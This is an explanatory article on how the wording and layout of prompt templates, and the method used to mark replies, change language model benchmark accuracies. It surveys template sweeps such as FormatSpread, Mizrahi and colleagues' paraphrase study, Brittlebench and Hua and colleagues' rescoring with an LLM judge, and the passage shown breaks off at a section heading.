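# How the choice of prompt template changes language model benchmark scores, and how models perform on templates they were not trained on

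## What a prompt template is and how a benchmark score depends on it

A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout around each benchmark question given to a language model. A benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the percentage it answers correctly. Evaluators usually report one accuracy per model, from one template, but different evaluators often use different templates for the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* quotes the templates that four code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, and no two of them match. If accuracy depends on the template, a difference between two models' published scores may come partly from a difference in templates.

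Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, defines a template as a mapping: it takes a raw question with its label and returns an instruction with an expected response. The accuracy under template *t* is then

A(*t*) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N,

where N is the number of questions and each m is 1 if the model's reply to that question earns the mark and 0 if it does not.

### One question in two templates

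*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, uses a grade-school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options. The table shows a shortened form of the question in two invented templates. A slash stands for a line break, and braces mark the slots that the evaluator fills.

| Stage | Template 1 | Template 2 |
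|---|---|---|
| Template | Question: {question} / A. {option} / B. {option} / C. {option} / D. {option} / Answer: | Choose the correct option. {question} / [1] {option} / [2] {option} / [3] {option} / [4] {option} / Reply with "Option" and the number. |
| Prompt | Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of? / A. basalt / B. iron / C. magma / D. quartz / Answer: | Choose the correct option. What is the Earth's core mostly made of? / [1] basalt / [2] iron / [3] magma / [4] quartz / Reply with "Option" and the number. |
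| Model output | B | Iron makes up most of the core, so Option 2. |
| Mark, if the reply must begin with the expected label | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy over 1,000 such questions | 740 correct, 74% | 620 correct, 62% |

Both replies contain the right answer, but only one is marked correct. Some of the 12-point gap may therefore come from the marking rule, and some from questions where the model chose a different option. The two accuracies alone are not enough to tell how much each cause contributes.

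### The parts of a template

The two templates differ in several ways at once. Template 2 opens with an instruction and specifies the format of the reply, while template 1 does neither. They also use different punctuation, line breaks and option labels.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, describe prompt layout with a small grammar. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, a choice of upper or lower case, and a slot for text. Spaces, bars or line breaks join the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style and a wrapper, as in (A) or [A]. The grammar doesn't change the wording, so an accuracy gap between two of its formats comes from layout or from chance. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, had GPT-4o paraphrase existing prompts. Their twelve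 multiple-choice templates vary the instruction, the labels and the requested form of reply together. This is closer to how prompts vary among real evaluators, but an accuracy gap between two of these templates can't be attributed to any one change.

Some parts of a template have to change together. If the options go from letters to numbers, an instruction to answer with a letter and the marking rule have to change too. The wording of the expected answer is also a choice. For natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) pairs an input template with a target template that turns the numerical label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". Even a space can matter, because models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and most models treat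 a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before every option letter.

Two of the four GPQA-Diamond templates that Epoch AI quotes tell the model to think step by step before answering, which arguably changes the work the model does as well as the wording of the question.

### Pretrained models, instruction tuning and worked examples

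A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the prompt and repeating. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a large body of text, so a model that has only been pretrained continues documents. After template 2, it might add a fifth option or another quiz question, since either could plausibly follow.

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with its desired answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters, using more than 60 datasets with ten handwritten templates each, so templates are used in training as well as testing. Sadrieh distinguishes single-template tuning, which gives each dataset one template, from multi-template tuning, which presents the same sample in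 several wordings. There is reason to expect a model tuned on varied wordings to react less to a change of template than its untuned baseline (the same or a comparable pretrained model without the tuning), but this needs to be tested.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the filled template. A few-shot prompt also includes examples before it, which are other questions in the same layout with their answers. The examples show the model what kind of continuation the evaluator wants. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that they make the model less likely to reply outside the listed options, and that evaluators typically use five for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

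Using worked examples in a prompt also means choosing which ones to include, what order to put them in, and what to put between them. Gu and colleagues select five by hand for each benchmark and balance the answers, so that a set does not contain four As and one B. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between examples.

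### Three ways of marking

A correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the central difficulty of evaluation, because the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings are equivalent are themselves language models. Evaluators have three main ways of dealing with this problem.

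**Likelihood scoring** needs no written reply. The evaluator reads off the probability that the model gives each listed option as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the highest as the model's answer. Under template 1 this means comparing "A", "B", "C" and "D" directly after "Answer:", and the model earns the mark if "B" comes out on top. For an option *y* of several tokens after a prompt *x*, the log-probabilities add up:

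log P(*y* | *x*) = log p(y₁ | *x*) + log p(y₂ | *x*, y₁) + … + log p(y_m | *x*, y₁, …, y_{m−1}).

Each extra token can only lower an option's total log-probability. If every token had probability 0.5, a one-token option would have probability 0.5 and a three-token option 0.125, regardless of which was correct. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes, or by comparing it with the option's log-probability without the question.

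Length matters most in the cloze form of a question, which omits the list of options and scores "basalt", "iron" and the rest as direct continuations. Biderman and colleagues tested models from 2023 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, in cloze form and with lettered options. Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% in cloze form to 72.4% with lettered options, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing among four options would yield. Gu and colleagues found a similar split among 15 pretrained models and recommend running both forms and keeping the better score.

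Likelihood scoring also returns an answer when the model was about to write something other than one of the listed options. Under template 2 the reply began with "Iron", so a comparison of "1", "2", "3" and "4" at that position would rank four tokens that the model was not going to produce. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the prompt quotes a multiple-choice question and then asks how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, with five permitted numbers. In one example Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", an answer to the quoted question, and the five numbers together received about 5 × 10⁻¹². The scorer rescaled these probabilities and still returned a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether the reader was correct. Guo and colleagues propose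 checking the total probability on the permitted options, which reveals the problem without requiring the correct answers. Likelihood scoring also can't be used with many commercial interfaces, because they do not reveal the probabilities.

**Answer matching** lets the model write freely and extracts its answer by a fixed rule. Sclar and colleagues, for example, check whether the reply begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Such a rule accepts "B" under template 1 but rejects the longer reply under template 2. Searching the whole reply for "Option" and a number would find the answer in the longer reply, but it could misread a reply that discusses Option 1 before choosing Option 2. Matching can also penalize correct answers to questions without listed options. In an example from Hua and colleagues, "Fifty years" gets half credit under a common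 word-overlap score because the reference answer is "50 years".

**An LLM judge** is a second language model that decides whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. It should accept both replies about the Earth's core. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that, on hard mathematics problems, a judge works much better when given the correct answer. (Their title uses "answer matching" for this kind of judging, not for extraction by rule.) They measured agreement with a reliable rule-based checker on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer. However, Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can noticeably shift a benchmark score.

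A benchmark score can depend heavily on how answers are marked. In 2023, Hugging Face compared three implementations of MMLU with nearly identical prompts. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% when it had to generate the correct letter, 63.6% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 48.8% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The maintainers of the third implementation have since changed it to match the original MMLU implementation.

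### Measuring variation across templates

Suppose that an evaluator runs one model with five templates and obtains accuracies of 62, 64, 65, 70 and 74.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 335 / 5 | 67 |
| Median | the middle value | 65 |
| Spread | highest minus lowest, 74 − 62 | 12 |
| Interquartile range | 75th percentile minus 25th, 70 − 64 | 6 |
| Sample standard deviation | √(96 / 4), where 96 is the sum of squared distances from the mean | 4.9 |

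With so few values, the choice of method affects both measures of spread. Another common way of finding quartiles gives an interquartile range of 9, and dividing the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four gives a standard deviation of 4.4.

The measures can give different impressions of the same results because they use different parts of the data. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest accuracies, the interquartile range ignores both, and the standard deviation uses every value but gives more weight to those far from the mean. If the lowest accuracy fell from 62 to 32, the spread would rise to 42 and the standard deviation to 16.7, while the interquartile range would stay at 6. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried 30 separator characters with GPT-4o on MMLU. The best character gave 78.59% and the worst, a question mark, gave 32.97%, a spread of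 45.63 points, but the standard deviation was only 8.80 around a mean of 69.30. The question mark's score is more than four standard deviations below the mean and accounts for over half of the total squared deviation. It is therefore fair to say both that accuracy can vary by 46 points and that most separators give similar accuracy.

Adding a template can widen the spread but never narrow it, because a new score can only raise the maximum, lower the minimum, or leave both unchanged. Sclar and colleagues therefore call their spreads from ten sampled formats a lower bound. For the same reason, a spread over ten templates is not comparable with a spread over a hundred, even for the same model. The standard deviation can move either way. In the example, a sixth template scoring 67 would reduce it from 4.9 to 4.4.

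Chance also contributes to score differences between prompts. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures (settings for the randomness of token choice) with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of one implementation varied by about as much, and the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI considers prompt effects typically small for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one. Its test is consistent with that view, but GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions are too few to rule out a real effect of a few points.

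When the purpose is to compare models, their order may matter more than their scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two templates put the same K models in the same order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Hugging Face's figures for eight models show what the number can hide. Between the implementation that generates a letter and the one that compares full answer texts, the squared rank differences sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. Despite this high correlation the leader changed, from LLaMA-65B to Falcon-40B.

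All these measures are based on averages over questions. A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly with each of two templates could get the same 65 right both times, or switch between right and wrong on as many as 70 questions. For this reason, Sadrieh argues that sensitivity to wording is better measured on individual examples.

### New questions, new templates and new tasks

A test can give an instruction-tuned model a new question, a new template or a new task. Ordinary test sets contain new questions, often in a familiar template. A template is new, or unseen, if no example in instruction tuning used it, even if the task is familiar. For a model tuned on science questions in template 1, template 2 would be new even if the model had already trained on the question about the Earth's core. A held-out task is a type of task that instruction tuning left out entirely, so its questions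 and templates are also new.

Researchers have defined held-out tasks differently. Some counted a task as unseen if its dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues counted a task as unseen only if tuning included no dataset of the same type, so they tuned a separate model for each group of tasks they tested. To test natural language inference, they also excluded paraphrase datasets from tuning. Sanh and colleagues similarly held out four whole types of task.

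A model that handles one kind of novelty may not handle another. It may answer new questions well in template 1 because it has learned to produce a letter after "Answer:", and lose accuracy when that cue disappears. Another model may handle every rewording of a familiar task and still fail at an unfamiliar one. Even good results on held-out tasks can hide differences between templates, because they are often averaged. A mean of 67 could come from five scores of 67 or from five scores ranging from 62 to 74. Sanh and colleagues report the median with the interquartile range, which shows this variation. When a model fails on a held-out task, the cause is also unclear, because the task, the questions and the template all changed together. Isolating the effect of the template requires testing the same model on the same questions with seen and unseen templates.

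A template is called "unseen" if it was not used in instruction tuning. It may still resemble text from pretraining, which can include pages of quiz questions with their answers, as Sanh and colleagues point out. If a developer keeps its tuning data private, outside evaluators cannot determine which templates were used in tuning.

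## Sweeps that run the same model and questions under many templates

A sweep runs one model on the same questions under many templates and records an accuracy for each template. Since the model and questions stay the same, differences between the accuracies come from the templates, the marking of the replies, or chance. Testing 320 templates on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 runs for a single model and task, so researchers have to choose which templates to try and how many questions to run on each. Both choices affect the spread of accuracies they find.

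### Generating equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues built their layout grammar into a tool called FormatSpread, which takes the format supplied with a task and generates equivalent ones. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order, with the same descriptors. "Passage: {text} Answer: {text}" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - {text} ANSWER - {text}", but not to "Text: {text} Reply: {text}".

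FormatSpread uses a few extra rules to keep the formats coherent. It puts a line break between a descriptor and its text only if there is also one between the fields. When the option labels change, it rewrites the instruction and the worked examples to match.

### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues found that similar formats do not have similar accuracies. They built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected for three numbers in random order. Evaluators therefore can't save runs by starting from a single format and making small improvements.

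FormatSpread instead treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one without wasting money on the rest. Each format is a machine (an "arm"), and its unknown payout rate is its accuracy on the full set of questions. To pull an arm, the tool runs the model on a small batch of new questions in that format. It chooses the next arm by a method called Thompson sampling:

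1. Every format *i* starts with the same Beta distribution, a probability distribution over accuracies between 0 and 1. If the task's original format has accuracy *x*, the parameters are β = 5 and α = 5*x*/(1 − *x*), which centres the distribution on *x*. (The tool raises α to 1.1 if it would otherwise be lower.)
2. The tool draws one random value from each format's current distribution, Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ), where Nᵢ is the number of questions tried so far in that format and Sᵢ the number answered correctly.
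3. It runs the next batch in the format with the highest draw and updates that format's counts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half the budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format. The counts carry over, but the tool now picks the lowest draw each time.

Suppose the original format scores 60%. Every format then starts at Beta(7.5, 5), with a mean of 0.60. If one of them gets 15 of its first 20 questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of about 0.69 and less uncertainty. A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets another batch. A format with many wrong answers rarely produces a high draw, so it gets little of the budget during the search for the best format.

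To test the method, Sclar and colleagues gave it 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 runs per task, then scored the formats it picked as best and worst on all the questions. The spread between them was within 1 point of the true spread among all 320. Dividing the budget equally, at 160 questions per format, came within 4 points. Another bandit method, which adds a bonus to the estimated accuracy of little-tested formats, came within 11 points.

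### How large the spreads were

The main experiments used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were other classification tasks, and each task had 1,000 questions. Sclar and colleagues kept the worked examples and their order fixed within each task, because both also affect accuracy.

Sclar and colleagues first sampled ten formats per task for Llama 2 and Falcon models, with one or five worked examples and likelihood scoring. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest spread for Llama-2-13B was 76 points. They estimated that sampling twenty formats instead of ten would widen the spread by 5 points or more on about 17% of tasks.

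For two larger models they ran the bandit search over 320 formats, with 40,000 runs per task.

| Model | Marking | Median spread | A quarter of tasks had at least | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Likelihood scoring | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer matching | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

The two rows are scored differently because OpenAI's interface did not provide all the probabilities. GPT-3.5 was scored by answer matching, which generally gave wider spreads, so its lower median is more notable. In the ten-format experiment, answer matching raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. GPT-3.5's mean spread was 11.0, well above its median, so a minority of tasks account for much of its sensitivity.

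### Reversals in the order of two models

A change of template doesn't affect all models equally, so it can reverse which of two models scores higher. Sclar and colleagues took a format in which one model led another by at least 2 points, switched both models to a different format, and estimated the probability that the other model then led by at least 2 points. It was 0.141 for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and 0.140 for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

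Sclar and colleagues checked the reversals with McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Both leads were statistically significant at the 5% level in 76% of the reversals between Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and in 47% of those between Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. A significant result in one format is evidence that the lead would hold on further questions in that format, but it is not evidence about other formats. Two evaluators using different formats could therefore publish significant results that name opposite winners, and both be right about the format they used.

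Reversals are possible because different formats work best for different models. When one format scored higher than another with Llama-2-7B, it also scored higher with Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two models' results were unrelated. For Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format scored higher 61% of the time.

### Rewording the instruction

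*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) varied the wording of the instruction instead of the layout, across about 6.5 million model runs. It covered 39 tasks from three benchmarks: LMENTRY, which has simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and two selections from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The main experiments used 16 open instruction-tuned models, and a smaller experiment added four OpenAI models.

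For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases in three ways: it rephrased an existing instruction, it described the task and wrote new instructions from the description, or it did the same in three separate calls. An annotator read every paraphrase and removed those that were incoherent or described a different task. This left 2,186 of 2,429 paraphrases for LMENTRY and 2,209 of 2,615 for BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator checked a sample of 375, and both annotators judged more than 85% of the sample correct. The remaining 14 tasks, from BIG-bench Lite, each used 7 to 12 instructions that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them.

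Very small edits sometimes had large effects, and the direction depended on the model. When "Write a word that does not include the letter" became "Write a word that does not have the letter", Falcon-7B fell from 81% to 19%, while Flan-T5-XL rose from 42% to 73%. There are only 26 possible questions of this kind, one per letter, so Falcon-7B's fall probably means 5 correct answers instead of 21. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose these examples for their large score changes from a very large number of template pairs, so figures that use all the templates are better evidence.

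One such figure is Kendall's W, which measures how well *m* templates agree when each ranks the same *n* models. For each model *i*, Rᵢ is the sum of its ranks over all the templates, and R̄ is the mean of these sums:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

If the models rank in the same order under every template, their rank sums differ as much as possible and W is 1. If the orders are unrelated, each model gets a mix of high and low ranks, so the sums are nearly equal and W is close to 0. With many templates and few ties, W nearly equals the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

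With GPT-3.5's paraphrases, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. There was also disagreement among the handwritten instructions, with W from 0.32 to 0.91. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because Mizrahi and colleagues used 100 questions per template. That gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 5 points, enough to swap models with similar scores. But differences between instructions were still statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases.

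Individual pairs of templates could disagree much more. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. In one BIG-bench Hard example, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one template and ninth with another. But a task with 200 paraphrased templates has 19,900 pairs, so the most extreme pair is a poor guide to how much rankings would usually differ between two evaluators who each choose a template.

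### Which score to report

A single template gives an unreliable score, so Mizrahi and colleagues propose evaluating each model on many templates and choosing how to summarize the results based on who will use them.

| Metric | Calculation | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum performance | Accuracy with the best template | A developer building an application around one fixed template |
| Average performance | Mean accuracy over all templates | A model developer reporting how well a new model copes with different wordings |
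| Combined performance score | Maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)) | Someone choosing a model for a product with many uses, such as a general chatbot |

The combined score penalizes a model whose best result is far above its average. On an LMENTRY task about rhymes, Falcon-7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. The bracketed factor is then 1 − (0.74 − 0.17) = 0.43, and the combined score is about 0.32. A model with the same maximum and an average of 0.67 would score about 0.69.

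The choice of metric changed which models ranked highest. On LMENTRY, models built on LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 in maximum performance but had lower averages, because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction also differed from the top three by maximum or average performance.

The maximum score tends to rise as an evaluator tries more templates, partly because some score well by chance on the questions used, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen template on fresh questions. The average score depends on which paraphrases are in the set. Leaving incorrect paraphrases in barely changed the model rankings on any task but one, and that exception seems to come from an error in the task's marking script. An evaluator could therefore skip checking paraphrases by hand, which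 is the most laborious part of the method.

The OpenAI models were also sensitive to small edits. With text-davinci-002, replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised accuracy from 8% to 85%. To find each model's best paraphrase without running every paraphrase on every question, Mizrahi and colleagues tried all the paraphrases on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and only the best 10 on the remaining questions. Across the four models and ten LMENTRY tasks, the best paraphrase beat the original instruction by a statistically significant margin in 26 of 40 cases. But the original beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, so scores on a benchmark's own wording may overstate how well a model performs on a typical paraphrase.

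### Whether a good template works for other models

Models would be easier to compare fairly if some templates worked well for all of them. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) looked for such templates with 21 models, 19 of them without instruction tuning, on four text classification datasets. They built each template from four parts: the wording around the input, the wording around the answer, the separator between the two, and the separator between worked examples. Combining these parts gave 216 templates for a film review sentiment dataset and 168 for each of the other three.

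To test whether good templates transfer between models, they ran the 19 untuned models on 30 random templates and listed the ten best for each model. On average, even the tenth-best template reached 90% of the best template's score. They then compared two models' lists by dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. Two unrelated lists of ten out of 30 would share about three templates, giving a value of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models had a value above 0.5 on any dataset, which requires at least seven shared templates. Even models from the same family, with similar architecture and training data, often had different best templates.

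The best templates also changed when Voronov and colleagues kept the same model but varied something else, such as the worked examples or the method for turning the model's probabilities into a label. They looked for bad components that evaluators could avoid and found none. Some of the best templates combined parts that did poorly in other templates.

Using one template for every model therefore favours the models that the template suits. Voronov and colleagues recommend either averaging over several templates or giving each model its own best template, though finding the best one for every model takes a lot of computation. They also propose template ensembles, which average the probabilities a model gives each label under several templates. On the film reviews, ensembles of five raised Llama-2-70B's mean accuracy from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. The method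 takes five times as many runs, and the scores depend on an aid that ordinary users do not have.

### Sweeps since 2025

All of these sweeps tested models from 2024 or earlier. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) later released DOVE, a public dataset of about 250 million model predictions on questions in many prompt forms. Other researchers can use it to compare templates without running the models again.

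*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Many of the paper's prompt changes alter the question itself, so they are not template changes in the sense used here. Some change individual words, for example by adding typos with a 50% chance of one in each word, and others paraphrase the question. The changes closest to a new template are padding, which puts five spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at each end of the text, and added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

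The table gives the highest minus the lowest score within each group of changes, counting the unaltered prompt.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.6 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 16.6 | 3.2 |

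Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones. The word-level results support this, but the padding results do not. Adding quotation marks at both ends cut Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 78.6% to 76.8%. Both commercial models stayed within 5 points on the changes that most resemble a new template.

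These figures are not directly comparable with the spreads from FormatSpread. Each group contains only three to six changes, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks, so a gain on one benchmark can cancel a loss on another. The figures are also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5 on paraphrased questions ran from 1.2 to 12.4 points.

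Model order remained unstable. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, although this counts even a swap between two neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. With worked examples, both of these rose to 0.74 and nearly all the others to 0.90 or more.

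To measure changes on individual questions, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the marks in two. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt variants under which the model answers question *i* correctly. Then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The variance of pᵢ, the share of prompt variants under which the model gets question i right, measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures how much answers switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes, and is zero if none do. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right under half the variants. The total variance is 0.1275, of which switching contributes 0.025, or about 20%.

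Switching accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once and so could not separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs. The shares also depend on which changes are tested. This set included typos in half the words, and a milder set would give lower figures.

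*Brittlebench* provides only limited evidence about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.79 points to typos, deleted words and extra spaces when it answered directly, and 2.38 points when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore helped little against these errors, but the test did not include new templates. Epoch AI's small test of gpt-oss, a reasoning model, found no significant effect of the prompt. Both commercial models in *Brittlebench* date from 2025, so its results may not apply to later models.

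### Causes and realistic templates

A sweep measures how much accuracy changes but doesn't identify the cause. Sclar and colleagues found that, on a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% with likelihood scoring but lowered it from 61% to 33% with answer matching. Neither result alone shows whether the colons help or harm the model's understanding of the passage. In *Brittlebench*, quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's score with worked examples to 10.7%, well below chance, which suggests that many replies contained no answer in the required form. Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring explains much of the variation in such studies.

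Attempts to predict the spread from properties of the prompt have had modest success. Sclar and colleagues found that the average length of a task's prompts had little relation to its spread. Separators and numbering styles sometimes made a clear difference on their own, while capitalization almost never did. They also examined the model's internal state just before it began its answer. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart from that state tended to have a larger spread. The correlation was 0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five. This shows that the format affects the model's internal state, but not how that effect changes the answer. Voronov and colleagues leave the question of why templates matter to future work. A more recent paper, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), studies this question using template changes, paraphrases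 and reordered instructions.

The spread also gives every template equal weight, however unlikely people are to write it. FormatSpread's grammar allows separators such as a double colon and can produce odd sequences such as a full stop followed by a semicolon. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to write some of these formats. They manually checked ten formats on each of 20 tasks and estimated that under 20% had unnatural character combinations, and they report large spreads even without such formats. Most formats also gave scores much closer together than the extremes. With 500 formats per task, the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B's accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. To estimate how much accuracy varies for real users, researchers would need to weight templates by how often people write each kind of prompt, which none of these sweeps does.

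## Rescoring the same answers to see how much variation comes from the marking

A template can change the wording of a correct reply so that the marking rule rejects it, as in the Earth's core example. Hua and colleagues argue that this explains much of the template sensitivity in earlier studies. They find high sensitivity surprising in instruction-tuned models, because tuning collections already present tasks in many templates. To test their explanation, they marked the same models' answers under the same templates with both a standard automatic method and an LLM judge.

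### Two ways of marking under twelve templates

Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models always generated the most probable next token, to keep random variation out of the replies.

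The standard method depended on the benchmark. Hua and colleagues used likelihood scoring for three multiple-choice benchmarks, but only on the open models. For NarrativeQA, which asks about novels and film scripts, they measured word overlap with the reference answer. Its texts were too long for three of the open models, so only Llama 3.1 and the three proprietary models answered it. For MATH, a program extracted the final expression, simplified it and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no official marking rule, so only the judge marked it.

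The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and was told to ignore any explanation and decide whether the final answer matched the reference.

The largest reported contrast was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, chance level for four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean was 90.3% and its standard deviation 0.5 points. Since its best likelihood score was about equal to its mean under the judge, the low scores probably do not reflect missing knowledge. The paper's text also gives a spread of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can be at most about 2.5 points apart. For every open model except Qwen2, variation on this benchmark was much higher with likelihood scoring than with the judge.

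The order of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Standard method | Standard method | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood scoring | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | Likelihood scoring | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Likelihood scoring | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
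| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | not run |
| MATH | Equivalence check | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | none | none | 0.81 |

(For NarrativeQA with word overlap, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of the 0.59 in its table.)

On GPQA-Diamond, the order of the four open models still varied between templates when the judge scored the answers. The average rank correlation was 0.50. Swapping first with second and third with fourth would give 0.6, so templates often disagreed by more than that. The correlation of 0.90 for all seven models is less informative about models with similar scores. On ARC-Challenge, the three proprietary models all had higher mean scores than every open model, and a gap like that raises the correlation even if the open models keep changing places. The same thing probably happened on GPQA-Diamond.

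Hua and colleagues take the MATH result as evidence that a carefully designed rule can be as stable as a judge. But the MATH templates also differed less from one another than the other templates did. Most changed only a heading such as "Problem" or "Solution", and the prompts included worked examples. Either the small changes or the worked examples could have kept the variation low.

Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023. Using the judge to mark its answers cut the standard deviation of its scores from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the mean from 37% to 56%, so newer models do not explain the stability. However, all the models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the results do not show how much of the variation that Voronov and colleagues found in untuned models came from marking.

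### Individual answers that still change

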